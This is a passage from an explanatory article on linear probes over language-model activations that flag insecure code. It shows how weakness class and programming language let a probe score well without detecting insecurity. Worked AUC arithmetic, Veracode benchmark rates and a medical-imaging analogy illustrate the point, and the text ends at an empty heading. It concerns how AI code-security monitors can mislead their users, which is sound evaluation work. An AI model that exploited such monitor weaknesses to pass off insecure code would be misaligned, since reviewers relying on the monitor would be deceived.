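# Weakness class and programming language as shortcuts for probes that detect insecure code

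## What a code-insecurity probe is and how class and language enter its data

A code-insecurity probe is a small classifier that takes the internal state of a language model as input and estimates whether a piece of code is insecure. The model may have written the code or may only be reading it. In both cases, researchers train only the classifier and leave the model unchanged. Probes are attractive because models now write a good deal of production code, human reviewers can't keep up, and a probe adds almost no computation to what the model already does. In *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, Wiryadi (2026) envisions an open model that reviews the output of a closed coding agent, with a probe on the open model to flag changes worth a second look.

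Models write insecure code far more often for some kinds of flaw and some programming languages than for others. A probe can therefore score well by recognising the kind of flaw or the language, without detecting whether the particular code is secure. How much this affects a probe depends on where its training data came from.

### Activations, probes and AUC

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each token. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and each activation contains 4,096 numbers. A 200-token answer therefore produces 32 × 200 = 6,400 activations.

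The usual probe is a logistic regression. It takes one vector h and computes

score = w·h + b

where w holds one weight for each number in h, w·h is the sum of the products, and b is a constant. The function 1/(1 + e^(−score)) turns the score into a probability. Training adjusts w and b until these probabilities fit the labels, 1 for insecure and 0 for secure, as closely as possible. Many researchers keep the probe this simple on purpose. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method, describes evidence that more complex probes can memorise surface patterns in their training data, in which case a high score is a fact about the probe and not about the model.

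A probe's designer has to choose which layer and token position to use, and the choice changes what the probe can do. Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, take the activation at the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any code, so their probe predicts whether the code will be insecure. Yan and Yao (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation*, average over all the tokens of the finished answer. *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* (2025) uses the last token position. Wiryadi tries several layers and several ways of combining tokens and keeps whichever does best in cross-validation; the best layer ranges from 7 to 21 across five models. These choices can make a large difference. Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know but Can't Linearly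 Say*, found that their way of combining tokens raised the probe's score by 0.117, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1.

That scale is the AUC (also written AUROC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen insecure sample scores above a randomly chosen secure one. Suppose a probe gives three insecure samples the scores 2.1, 0.9 and −0.4, and two secure samples the scores 0.3 and −1.2. The insecure sample scores higher in five of the six possible insecure-secure pairs, all except −0.4 against 0.3, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tied pair would count as half.

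AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the constant b, which shifts every score by the same amount, has no effect on it. A constant that differed between groups of samples could have a very large effect, and this is how weakness class and programming language influence AUC.

### What a weakness class gives away

Security researchers sort flaws by the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a community-developed list that MITRE publishes. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* explains that each entry identifies a type of flaw, whereas a specific flaw in a product gets a CVE identifier once the flaw is public. For example, CWE-89 is SQL injection, in which a program pastes user input into a database query, which lets an attacker rewrite the query. CWE-787 is the out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes data before the beginning or past the end of the memory it set aside.

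These categories are defined abstractly, but code samples from the same category often share a language, library or task. MITRE's *CWE-89* and *CWE-787* both carry the grade "Base", which means a weakness mostly independent of any resource or technology. Yet CVE Find's *CWE-787 Detail*, a copy of the MITRE record, lists C and C++ as languages where out-of-bounds writes occur often, so the class almost identifies the language. SQL injection can occur in many languages, but the record in GCVE's *CWE 89* links it to SQL and database servers, and a sample will usually load a database library and build a query. Python code with unsafe deserialization (CWE-502), where a program turns untrusted bytes back into objects, often uses the pickle library. Improper certificate validation (CWE-295) appears in code that opens HTTPS connections.

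All of this shows in the secure samples as well. A safe database query is still a database query.

Activations reflect these differences strongly. Melo and colleagues trained probes to tell one weakness class from another using only the vulnerable functions in a set of C code, and the median AUC over pairs of classes was 0.877. When they used the same kind of probe to tell vulnerable functions from fixed ones, the best result was 0.648. The comparison is a little unfair, because two classes come from unrelated code, while a vulnerable function and its fix are nearly identical. And in the model they examined most closely, probes separated some similar memory-safety classes rather poorly, at 0.58 to 0.72. Still, in any dataset where class predicts the label, a linear probe is likely to pick up class more easily than vulnerability.

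### Building a dataset of model-written code

For code that a model writes itself, the work goes roughly as follows.

1. Choose prompts by class and language. Yan and Yao took Python tasks for five weakness classes from four existing collections. Sternfeld and colleagues used CWEval, a benchmark with tasks in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python and 19 to 25 classes in each language.
2. Sample completions. Yan and Yao drew ten answers per prompt with random sampling on. Sternfeld and colleagues turned random sampling off and varied the prompts instead, with 18 small edits for every token, some as slight as one changed letter.
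3. Label each completion as secure or insecure, with a static analyser (a tool that inspects code without running it) or with security tests that run it.
4. Run the model over the text and store the activations at the chosen layer and position.
5. Train the probe on one part of the data and test it on the rest.

Both labelling methods have problems. Yan and Yao rely on the static analyser CodeQL and acknowledge that it misses an unknown share of flaws. CWEval tests function and security separately, but Sternfeld and colleagues focus on a combined label, "functional and secure", so a program that fails may be insecure or may simply not work. When CodeLlama wrote C from the unedited prompts, 85% of its programs did not work, and only 5% worked but were insecure. A probe for the combined label could therefore do well there by detecting broken code.

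A random split in step 5 can also put near-copies in both the training and test sets, because completions of the same prompt resemble each other. Wiryadi avoids this problem in human-written code by keeping each project entirely in one set. Melo and colleagues keep each function and its fix in the same set, and report that the splitting method alone changed their AUC by up to 0.055.

A cell is all the samples that share one weakness class and one language, and its insecure rate is the share of those samples labeled "insecure". Insecure rates start to differ across cells between steps 2 and 3. The researcher decides how many prompts and completions go into each cell, but how many of those completions are insecure depends on the model. A dataset with exactly 200 samples in every cell can still have one cell that is mostly insecure and another that is almost entirely secure.

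Rates of vulnerable code can differ widely between weakness classes. On one benchmark, Yan and Yao's Llama model produced vulnerable code for 5.9% of certificate-validation tasks and 64.7% of deserialization tasks. The rate within a class also varies with the prompts. When they built their training data from other prompts, Yan and Yao found that ordinary prompts relatively seldom led to vulnerable deserialization code.

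One remedy is to ask for insecure code where it is scarce. Yan and Yao did this by adding instructions such as "skip input validation" to prompts. The wording of the prompt then predicts the label, which replaces one shortcut with another. They kept these samples out of probe training.

### Two classes, and a predictor that ignores the code

An invented dataset has 100 Python completions from deserialization tasks, 80 of them insecure, and 100 from certificate-validation tasks, 20 of them insecure. An identity-only baseline takes only a sample's class as input and outputs that class's insecure rate, so it gives every deserialization sample 0.8 and every certificate-validation sample 0.2. A version for languages works the same way.

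The baseline classifies 160 of 200 samples correctly when scores above 0.5 count as insecure. Its AUC is 0.80, because across the 10,000 possible insecure–secure pairs it scores the insecure sample higher in 6,400, the same in 3,200 and lower in 400. Yet it cannot distinguish a dangerous deserialization sample from a safe one, because both get the same score. Belinkov asks whether an imaginary probe's performance of 87.8 is high or low, and the answer depends on how well a simpler predictor would do. In this dataset, a probe with an AUC of 0.82 would improve very little on the class label alone.

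A real probe can recover the class from h, even though it does not receive the class as a separate input. Suppose that some direction in the activations separates deserialization code from certificate code. Weight along that direction adds a roughly constant amount to the score of every deserialization sample, which is the group-dependent constant that raises AUC. Class is then a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the dataset but is not the property the researchers want to detect.

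A probe can use a shortcut even when the activations also contain a good signal of insecurity. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even under very favourable conditions. They assume that the activation splits cleanly into features of the concept and other features, and that the concept's features alone classify every training sample correctly. Even if the other features line up with the label only on the samples closest to the decision boundary, a classifier that maximizes the margin will still put weight on them, because this moves those samples further from the boundary. Logistic regression tends towards the same solution if training runs long enough on separable data.

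The theorem describes an idealised case, and practical probes usually penalise large weights and stop training early. But the problem is probably worse for insecure code than in the theorem's case. If the 0.648 from Melo and colleagues is representative, the features of insecurity fall far short of separating secure from insecure code perfectly, so a probe that uses weakness class gains accuracy as well as margin.

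### Datasets of vulnerable functions and their fixes

Another kind of dataset starts from existing code. Researchers collect security patches and label the function before each patch as insecure and the function after it as secure. Wiryadi trains on Python pairs from SVEN, a dataset of this kind, that cover four weakness classes. The main dataset of Melo and colleagues has 1,618 pairs of C code from real fixes.

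Each insecure function here is paired with one secure function of the same weakness class and language. Half the functions in each class-language cell are therefore insecure, so the identity-only baseline gives every sample a score of 0.5 and its AUC drops to chance.

Such pairs have their own problems. In the C dataset, the vulnerable versions are 20% longer on average, though Melo and colleagues found that their best scores barely changed after they removed the effect of length. They also acknowledge that their probes may partly respond to general differences between code before and after an edit. The activations also come from a model reading code it did not write, so good results may not carry over to a model writing its own code. Wiryadi leaves testing on code from real coding agents to future work.

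Probes trained on model-written data can also avoid the class shortcut, but each probe then covers less. Yan and Yao pair secure and insecure answers to the same prompt and train a separate probe for each class. Sternfeld and colleagues train a separate probe for each combination of model, language and class. A probe trained on a single class can't use class to tell secure code from insecure code. Class or language can become a shortcut when one probe covers many classes or languages, as a monitor for everyday coding would have to.

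### Predicting insecure code and representing it

Whether it is legitimate for a probe to use the weakness class depends on the claim being made. If the claim is only that the probe predicts insecure code, class is ordinary evidence, much as a driver's age is for a car insurer. If four in five deserialization samples are insecure, a reviewer with limited time has good reason to look at deserialization code first. The predictions will get worse if a new model or new prompts change these rates, but that affects the probe's reliability, not whether class is legitimate evidence.

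Saying that the model represents its code as insecure is a much bigger claim. It means that the model's activations distinguish an unsafe piece of code from a safe one that does the same job. The toy baseline reaches 0.80 without this information, so a score of 0.80 on that dataset cannot support the claim.

Even good evidence that a model represents a property would not show that the model uses it. Belinkov stresses that researchers train the probe and the model separately, so a probe can find a property in the activations that plays no part in the model's output. Yan and Yao tested this by switching off attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, one at a time and measuring how the model's preference for secure code changed. Among the 256 heads with the best probe accuracy for each class, accuracy rank had almost no correlation with causal effect (at most 0.072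 in absolute value), although looking only at the top 256 of 1,024 heads would weaken any correlation. They then tried to steer the model towards secure code by altering its activations at selected heads. For cross-site scripting, a flaw that lets attackers run scripts in other people's browsers, altering heads picked by probe accuracy cut the share of vulnerable answers by 2.0 percentage points, while altering heads picked by causal effect cut it by 37.3. For unsafe deserialization, the reductions were much closer, at 41.2 and 45.1 points.

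## Three readings of a high probe score

Suppose one probe covers many weakness classes and several programming languages, and its AUC over all the samples together (the pooled AUC) is 0.85. There are at least three possible explanations. The probe may mostly be recognising the class or the language (the shortcut reading). It may have found a single signal of insecurity that models carry across classes and languages (the shared-signal reading). Or it may have combined many unrelated signals, one for each kind of flaw (the separate-flaws reading). Few papers state any of these readings outright, and some results favour two at once.

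A little notation makes the disagreement precise. For each cell g, let a_g be the average activation of the secure samples, and let d_g be the average change from secure to insecure. The activation of any sample in the cell is then

h = a_g + y·d_g + noise

where y is 1 for insecure code and 0 for secure code. The probe's score is w·h + b, so it contains a term w·a_g that is the same for every sample in the cell. All three readings accept that a_g differs a lot between cells. They differ over d_g. On the shortcut reading, d_g is too small for the probe to find. On the shared-signal reading, it points in roughly the same direction in every cell. On the separate-flaws reading, it is large, but its direction changes from class to class.

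### The probe mostly recognises the class or language

The strongest version of the shortcut reading is that a pooled score is no evidence that a probe detects insecurity until someone has controlled for both weakness class and programming language. The main argument for this is that probes learn large, simple differences first, and that class and language are the largest differences available.

The start of training shows why. If w begins at zero and the dataset has equal numbers of insecure and secure samples, the first step moves w along the difference between the average insecure activation and the average secure one. In the invented dataset of deserialization and certificate-validation code, with insecure rates of 80% and 20%, the difference works out as

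0.6(a_D − a_C) + 0.8d_D + 0.2d_C

where D stands for deserialization and C for certificate validation. The 0.6 arises because deserialization code makes up 80% of the insecure samples but only 20% of the secure ones. If the gap between the two classes is ten times as long as d_D and d_C, the class term is at least six times as long as the other two terms together. A probe that penalises large weights heavily, or stops training early, will stay close to this direction. Better training would not remove the problem, because class really does predict the label in this dataset.

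The size of the insecurity signal in real models is harder to determine. In *SAGE*, Shan, Qian and colleagues (2026) define the vulnerability signal at each layer as the difference between the average vulnerable activation and the average safe one. They find that it makes up less than 5% of the total activation magnitude in deep layers. They argue that a classifier that relies on the final layer will either default to the more common label or fall back on stylistic cues. This is a plausible mechanism for shortcuts, but the 5% figure supports it less than it seems to. Much of an activation's magnitude can come from a background that is the same for every sample, and a linear probe can cancel that background with the constant b. The probe's performance depends on how d_g compares with the noise and with the gaps between cells.

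*Do Fine-Tuned LLMs Understand Vulnerabilities?* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to stating the shortcut reading directly, but it studies fine-tuned detectors, where training changes the language model itself. The researchers fine-tuned five models and built two datasets, one contrasting vulnerable functions with unrelated safe code and the other contrasting them with their own patched versions. Models trained without explicit reasoning scored well against unrelated code but wrongly flagged many of the patched functions. Their predictions also got worse when the researchers rewrote code without changing its meaning. Training on explicit reasoning reduced these failures, but the models then missed more real vulnerabilities.

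Huang and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning often teaches a model what vulnerable code tends to do instead of what makes it vulnerable. This shortcut is broader than weakness class, and the finding applies to probes only by analogy. The analogy is close, though, because a probe that had learned to detect database code would show the same pattern.

*Calibration Without Comprehension* (2026) reports a similar failure on 834 samples from the Linux kernel, which cover 74 weakness classes and include vulnerable functions alongside their patches. Across eight off-the-shelf models and 15 fine-tuned variants, the best detection score was 52.1%, against 50% for guessing. The paper attributes this to fine-tuning adapting a model's outputs to the training data without adding security reasoning. But these scores measure only the models' answers, and a probe may find information in the activations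 that the answers don't show, as Wiryadi found with Python code.

### Models carry one signal of insecurity

The shared-signal reading relies on many flaws having the same structure. In SQL injection, untrusted input reaches a database query without a check. In path traversal it reaches a file path, in command injection a system command, and in cross-site scripting a web page. A model that tracks where data comes from and whether it has been checked could represent all four flaws in much the same way. Sternfeld and colleagues' results favour a version of this idea, since their probes did better on flaws in how code handles input than on flaws such as a weak cipher.

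A common signal might even extend to flaws with different structures. Security advisories, code reviews and commit messages use the same words, such as "vulnerable" and "fix", for a weak cipher and an unchecked path. A model that learned from this text could have a general representation of code that a security reviewer would reject. This is speculation about training data, but it is the best reply to the objection that the flaws look nothing alike.

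Two papers come close to stating this reading. Melo and colleagues describe a "unified relational vulnerability signal" in C code. The signal is relational in that it ranks two versions of a function better than it classifies a single version, and they leave open whether one direction is enough for every type of flaw. In *Security-by-Design for LLM-Based Code Generation*, Wendlinger, Kowatsch and colleagues (2026) argue that the security direction they extract should in theory not depend on the programming language.

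If there is one signal, uneven insecure rates can inflate or hide it but do not create it. For example, a probe might give insecure deserialization code a score of 5, secure deserialization code 4, insecure certificate code 2 and secure certificate code 1. It separates secure from insecure code perfectly within each class, so its within-cell AUC, which compares only samples from the same cell, is 1. Its pooled AUC depends on the mix of samples. With 100 samples per class and insecure rates of 80% for deserialization and 20% for certificates, the pooled AUC is 0.96. With rates of 50% in both classes, it is 0.75. With the original rates reversed, it is 0.36, which is worse than guessing, because most comparisons are then between insecure certificate code and secure deserialization code.

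So someone who holds the shared-signal reading can agree that pooled AUC is a bad measure. If it is, a low pooled score is no more conclusive than a high one.

### Insecurity is many separate properties

A weak cipher, an unchecked file path and an out-of-bounds write have little in common. The weak cipher is a bad choice, such as an old algorithm or a short key, and it is a flaw even if no attacker ever sends the program any input. The file path is missing a check, which is dangerous only because an outsider can control the path. The out-of-bounds write results from an error in arithmetic about lengths. There is no obvious reason why changing code from secure to insecure should move a model's activations in the same direction in all three cases.

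If different kinds of insecure code share no feature that a probe could detect, the right tool is a set of probes, one for each kind of flaw, rather than a single probe for all insecure code. A probe's failure on a class it wasn't trained on would then not be a defect.

The weakness class is also legitimate context on this reading. MD5, an old hash function, is a bad way to store passwords but a good way to spot duplicate files. To judge a call to MD5, a probe needs information about what the code is for, which is close to what the weakness class records. A single linear probe gives each feature the same weight everywhere, so it can distinguish these uses only if the model's activations already represent the combination of MD5 and password storage.

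Yan and Yao come closest to stating the separate-flaws reading when they describe their probes' signal as specific to each CWE. Their per-class probes reach 71–87% accuracy at each class's best layer, which is between 9 and 11 for four of the five classes and the last layer for certificate validation. The signal's spread across the model's 1,024 attention heads also varies by class. For certificate validation, 960 heads support a probe with at least 65% accuracy, while for path traversal none do.

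These differences are evidence for separate signals, but not proof. The same direction could be easier to read at different depths for different kinds of code. The accuracies may also be somewhat too high, because Yan and Yao report them on the same validation data they used to choose the best version of each probe.

The fixes differ between classes too. Yan and Yao had GPT-4.1 classify how the secure answer in each pair differed from the insecure one, and one author's labels for 200 pairs agreed fairly well with GPT-4.1's. For unsafe deserialization, 71.4% of the secure answers replaced a dangerous function with a safe one, and only 9.9% added a check. For cross-site scripting, the most common fix was an added check, at 44.3%. This is a difficulty for the shared-signal reading, because it shows that flaws that both involve untrusted input can look quite different in code.

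Other evidence for separate signals is weaker. *Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) reports that activation patterns in Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, vary by weakness class. Out-of-bounds writes, for example, produced a very large difference at layer 2 that soon faded. But the paper measures the length of each activation, not its direction, so two classes with different patterns could still share a direction.

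*A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* trains a separate probe and computes a separate correction vector for each of nine weakness classes. While the model writes, the method adds a class's vector to the activations whenever that class's probe detects a risk. This design suits separate flaws, but it would also work if all nine vectors pointed the same way.

Under the separate-flaws reading, it is hard to know where to stop dividing. The CWE list is a catalogue for security professionals, and models may not divide flaws along the same lines. In code injection (CWE-94), where an attacker gets a program to run code of their choosing, the secure answers mostly replaced a dangerous function, as they did for deserialization. But the replacements varied more, and Yan and Yao suggest that this is why steering with a single vector worked less well for code injection. If one class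 needs several probes, the division could continue until each probe detects a single unsafe function, which a text search could do instead.

### What each reading predicts

We can roughly estimate the AUC within cell g by assuming that w has length 1 and that the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ in every direction. The AUC is then Φ(w·d_g / (σ√2)), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. The term w·a_g cancels because both samples in each comparison come from the same cell.

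Suppose that a probe trained on any one class alone would reach 0.80 on that class. If all classes share one direction, a single probe for all of them also reaches 0.80, both within each class and on a class left out of its training data. If there are five classes with directions at right angles to each other, a probe that weights them equally reaches only 0.65 within each class. With 25 such classes, it reaches 0.57. It scores 0.50 on an unseen class whose direction is at right angles to all of theirs.

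The shared-signal and separate-flaws readings are two ends of a scale, with many possible cases between them. For example, if two classes' directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle), a probe that scores 0.80 on one class would score 0.66 on the other.

A probe that detects SQL injection in Python should also detect it in Java if the separate-flaws reading is correct, because the flaw is the same in both languages. The shortcut reading gives no reason to expect this transfer.

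The table applies to one probe for all classes unless otherwise noted. "Balanced training" means every cell has the same insecure rate in both the training and test data.

| Reading | Within-cell AUC | Unseen class | Unseen language | Balanced training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | About 0.5 | About 0.5 within the class | About 0.5 within each class | Pooled AUC falls to about 0.5 |
| Shared signal | Well above 0.5 in most cells | Nearly as good as on seen classes | Nearly as good as on seen languages | Pooled AUC may fall; within-cell AUC holds or rises |
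| Separate flaws | Above 0.5, but lower with more classes; a probe per class does better | About 0.5, except for closely related classes | Above 0.5 where the class is familiar and the flaw takes the same form | Within-cell AUC stays modest; a probe per class still does better |

### Results that fit more than one reading

Failed transfer to an unseen class doesn't prove that the probe learned a shortcut, because the separate-flaws reading predicts the same failure. The failure can also have more mundane causes. When probes scored at chance on C and C++ classes in early runs, Wiryadi left open whether the language, the sample size or the type of weakness was responsible.

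The failure is informative only when compared with the result of a second probe, trained on balanced data from the class the first probe had not seen. If the second probe does well on new samples from that class, the signal was there and the first probe had learned something else, which favours separate flaws. If the second probe also scores about 0.5, that favours the shortcut reading, provided there was enough training data. This condition matters because the probes in *A Mixture of Linear Corrections Generates Secure Code* had only about 50 to 150 training samples each.

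A fall in pooled AUC after balancing doesn't separate the three readings either, because under all three, class and language can raise a pooled score. The useful number is the within-cell AUC that remains.

Successful transfer is stronger evidence for a shared signal, but a probe can also transfer without one. The unseen class may closely resemble a class in the training data, as command injection resembles SQL injection. If the test samples for the unseen class come from several languages with different rates of insecure code, the probe can score above chance by recognising the language. If all the samples come from security patches, a probe that responds to edits in general would transfer to any class.

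## How much score weakness class and language alone can earn

On one large benchmark of model-written code, a predictor that uses only a sample's weakness class would reach an AUC of about 0.87. One that uses only the programming language would reach roughly 0.60 to 0.70 on the available data. Both figures can be calculated from the share of insecure samples in each group, without training a probe. They also depend on the number of samples in each group and on who or what labeled the samples as insecure.

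### Insecure rates in Veracode's tests

The clearest rates by class come from Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026). Veracode sells tools that scan code for flaws and fix them, so it has an interest in alarming results, as The Next Web's *AI writes half our code now* (2026) points out. But it has given the same tasks to each new batch of models since 2025, and its design suits comparisons between classes and languages.

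Veracode's *October 2025 GenAI Code Security Report Update* (2025) describes the method, which uses 80 tasks, five for each combination of four weakness classes and four languages (Java, JavaScript, C# and Python). Each task is a single function with some code missing and a comment describing what belongs there. In one Python task, the function has opened a database connection, and the missing code should fetch every column from the "users" table where the id matches the one provided. A model can use a prepared statement, which keeps the user's input separate from the query, or paste the input into the query text, which creates an SQL injection flaw. The prompt doesn't mention security. Veracode compiles the result if the language requires it, then runs its own static analyser to check for the flaw.

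Besides SQL injection, the classes are weak cryptographic algorithms (CWE-327), cross-site scripting (CWE-80) and log injection (CWE-117), in which a program writes user input to a log without cleaning it, which lets an attacker forge entries. The table shows the percentage of completions that passed the scan in the original 2025 report, Veracode's *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026), the July 2026 report and an October 2026 announcement by Veracode (2026). The second-to-last column is the unweighted average of the four classes.

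| Edition | SQL injection | Cryptography | Cross-site scripting | Log injection | Average of the four | Headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 80 | 86 | 14 | 12 | 48 | 55 |
| Spring 2026 | 82 | 86 | 15 | 13 | 49 | 55 |
| July 2026 | 83 | 87 | 15 | 12 | 49 | 56 |
| October 2026 | 84 | 87 | 18 | 13 | 51 | 62 |

According to Veracode, the split arises because prepared statements and strong ciphers are always the right choice, so a model can get these tasks right by using them every time. For the other two classes, it has to identify which variables contain user input, and a single function often doesn't contain enough information to do that. Models cleaned the data only occasionally, often because a variable name such as "username" suggested user input. The low rates therefore partly reflect the task design, and prompts with more surrounding code might produce different rates.

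Pass rates differ less between languages, except for Java. In the spring edition, models passed 62% of the Python tasks, 58% of the C# tasks and 57% of the JavaScript tasks, but 29% of the Java tasks. The July figures for Python and Java were 63% and 30%. Veracode suspects that the models learned from a lot of old Java code, some of it written before programmers recognised SQL injection as a problem.

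Java's low rate can't come only from the two hard classes. If models passed 29% of Java tasks overall, their pass rates on the four classes in Java add up to about 116 points. Even if they failed every Java task on cross-site scripting and log injection, they would average only 58% on SQL injection and cryptography. Across all four languages they average 84% on those two classes, so the other three languages must average about 93% or more. A predictor given the class can use this difference only if it is also given the language.

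### Why the class averages do not match the headline

The four class rates in the July 2026 report average 49%, but the headline rate is 56%. Each class has 20 of the 80 tasks, so the two numbers should nearly match if they cover the same models.

Veracode's published averages probably don't all come from the same set of results. *LLMs Are Getting Smarter, But Not Safer* (2026), the press release for the July edition, gives 56% as the average over more than 100 models. It also gives averages of 51% for models specialised in coding and 52% for general-purpose models, and an overall average can't be higher than the averages of both its parts. Veracode's *Is AI-Generated Code Secure?* (2026) groups the models by size, and those averages are also all below 56%, at 53.3%, 51.3% and 51.1%.

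The most likely explanation is that the headline figure covers only the newest models, while the class rates cover every model since testing began. October's announcement lists scores for 18 models, and they average 62%, the same as the headline figure. The class rates average about 51%.

The July numbers are also consistent with this. The top three of the 11 new models scored 68%, 62% and 62%, a fourth scored above 60%, and six scored between 50% and 53% (Underhill, 2026, *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*). The average across all 11 must therefore be between 55% and 57%.

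This leaves a gap of two or three points between the class average of 49% and the 51% or 52% for types of model, which code that doesn't compile could explain. Veracode counts such code but doesn't scan it, and its graphs leave out any group in which less than half the code compiles. Averages by class, language and model size can therefore cover slightly different samples. In the 2025 edition, the class rates averaged 47.9% and the language rates 50.7%, although both describe the same benchmark.

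The figures 83, 87, 15 and 12 are probably historical averages, and a probe dataset built from one recent model would have its own rates.

### Comparisons within groups and between groups

A pooled AUC is computed over insecure–secure pairs, some from the same group and the rest from two different groups. A group can be a weakness class, a language or a cell, and the algebra is the same for all three.

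Let I_g and S_g be the numbers of insecure and secure samples in group g, and let I and S be the totals over all groups. Let A_gk be the probability that an insecure sample from group g scores above a secure sample from group k, with ties counting as half. Then

pooled AUC = Σ_g Σ_k (I_g · S_k / (I · S)) · A_gk

Each term is a win rate multiplied by the share of pairs to which it applies. The terms with g = k are the comparisons within a group. If q is their total share,

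q = Σ_g I_g · S_g / (I · S)

then the sum splits into two parts:

pooled AUC = q × (AUC within groups) + (1 − q) × (AUC between groups)

Both AUCs on the right are averages weighted by the number of pairs. The equation is exact for any distribution of scores.

Only the first part is safe from the shortcut. In the second, a probe can win by ranking the groups correctly.

The value of q is usually small. With K groups of equal size and equal insecure rates, it is 1/K, so with 10 groups only a tenth of the pairs fall within a group. Unequal rates make q smaller, because a group in which nearly everything is insecure has few secure samples to compare against, and a group with no insecure samples has no internal pairs.

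### What weakness class earns in the Veracode case

Veracode did not train a probe, but suppose someone built a probe dataset with 100 completions from each of Veracode's four weakness classes, with the insecure rates from the July report.

| Class | Insecure | Secure | Pairs within the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log injection | 88 | 12 | 1,056 |
| Cross-site scripting | 85 | 15 | 1,275 |
| SQL injection | 17 | 83 | 1,411 |
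| Cryptography | 13 | 87 | 1,131 |
| Total | 203 | 197 | 4,873 |

There are 203 × 197 = 39,991 pairs of an insecure and a secure sample. Both samples come from the same weakness class in only 4,873 of these pairs, or 12%.

The identity-only baseline ranks log injection first, then cross-site scripting, SQL injection and cryptography. An insecure log-injection sample beats every secure sample from the other three classes, which is 88 × 185 = 16,280 wins. Insecure cross-site scripting samples add 85 × 170 = 14,450 wins, and insecure SQL samples add 17 × 87 = 1,479. The total is 32,209 wins, with 4,873 ties and 2,909 losses. The AUC is then

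(32,209 + 4,873/2) / 39,991 ≈ 0.87

If the predictor labels everything in the first two classes insecure and everything in the other two secure, it is right for 343 of the 400 samples, an accuracy of 86%.

A probe could also rank the classes in this same order and detect some insecurity within them. As long as class dominates the ranking, comparisons between classes have the same results as before, and only the 12% of pairs within a class can improve. Raising the AUC within classes from 0.5 to 0.7 adds 0.12 × 0.2, so the pooled AUC rises from 0.87 to 0.89. Perfect detection within every class would raise it to 0.93.

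An increase of 0.02 is easy to miss with 400 test samples, because the standard error of an AUC near 0.87 is also about 0.02. Comparing two predictors on the same samples is usually somewhat more precise.

A probe could instead let strong evidence from the code override the class. If the scores within each class follow normal distributions with the same spread, a probe that combined a within-class AUC of 0.7 with the exact class rates would reach an AUC of at most about 0.91. That is 0.04 above the baseline, a small gain for a signal that could be quite useful to a code reviewer.

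Worse, pooled AUC can lead a researcher to discard a probe that detects insecurity in favor of a predictor that doesn't. Suppose a probe ignores class and ranks an insecure sample above a secure one 70% of the time, whichever classes they come from. Its pooled AUC is 0.70, compared with 0.87 for a predictor that gives every SQL query the same score. The same mistake can happen when researchers use pooled AUC to choose a layer or a token position, because class tends to be easier to read from activations than vulnerability.

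Dividing the data by language as well leaves even fewer useful pairs. With equal numbers in each of the 16 cells, at most about 3% of all pairs share both class and language. Raising the within-cell AUC from 0.5 to 0.7 would then lift the pooled AUC by less than 0.01 if the comparisons between cells stayed the same.

### How the result changes with the mix of classes

The 0.87 comes from combining two very safe classes with two very unsafe ones. In a dataset with only SQL injection and cryptography, whose insecure rates are 17% and 13%, predicting from class alone would give an AUC of just 0.54.

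The baseline also depends on group sizes. If 40% of the samples are SQL tasks, 40% are cryptography tasks, and the two unsafe classes make up 10% each, the baseline falls from 0.87 to 0.79 with the same four insecure rates. A predictor's AUC on a benchmark with equal class sizes is therefore a poor guide to its AUC on ordinary coding work, where nobody controls the mix of tasks.

For two groups of equal size, there is a simple formula. If the insecure rates are p₁ and p₂, with p₁ the higher, and their average is r, the baseline's AUC is

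1/2 + (p₁ − p₂) / (8 · r · (1 − r))

If insecure code makes up 55% of one group and 45% of the other, the group alone gives a score of 0.55. Rates of 15% and 5% have the same ten-point gap but give 0.64, because insecure code is then three times as common in one group as in the other. Datasets from safer models, where insecure code is rarer, can therefore have strong shortcuts even if the gaps between classes look small.

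Academic data show gaps of similar size, at least between the classes that differ most. With Yan and Yao's rates of 5.9% for certificate validation and 64.7% for deserialization, weakness class alone would give an AUC of 0.82 on a dataset with equal numbers of both. A dataset with all their classes would probably give a lower AUC.

The newest models seem to pass 62% of Veracode's tasks on average, and how much class alone would earn on their code depends on which classes improved. If they still passed 84% of SQL injection tasks and 87% of cryptography tasks, they would have to pass about 38% in each of the other two classes, and class alone would earn about 0.75. If they instead passed every SQL injection and cryptography task, they would average only 24% in the other two classes, and class alone would earn about 0.90. A model that writes safer code overall can therefore produce a dataset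 with a stronger shortcut.

### Hospitals and pneumonia

This problem appeared in medical imaging some years earlier. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from two American hospital systems, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and Mount Sinai. About 34% of the Mount Sinai images were labeled as pneumonia, compared with about 1% of the NIH images.

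A network trained on both sources reached an AUC of 0.931 on new images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, at Indiana University. Other networks, trained to identify the hospital system, were right for more than 99.9% of images. The same arithmetic as for weakness classes gives an AUC of about 0.86 for ranking the images by hospital alone.

A drop in score at a new hospital could have other causes, such as different patients or different labelling. Zech and colleagues therefore varied the shortcut directly. They drew subsets of the images where the two hospital systems had the same pneumonia rate, and others where one system's rate was ten times the other's. With equal rates, the network did about as well at Indiana as on its own test images. With the tenfold difference, its score on its own test images rose, but this improvement did not carry over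 to Indiana.

The comparison with code is imperfect because a weakness class partly defines what counts as a flaw, whereas the hospital is not part of the definition of pneumonia, even though patients differ between hospitals. A doctor would want a pneumonia detector to ignore which X-ray machine the hospital uses, but a security reviewer might want a probe to take into account that the code is a database query.

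### What programming language earns

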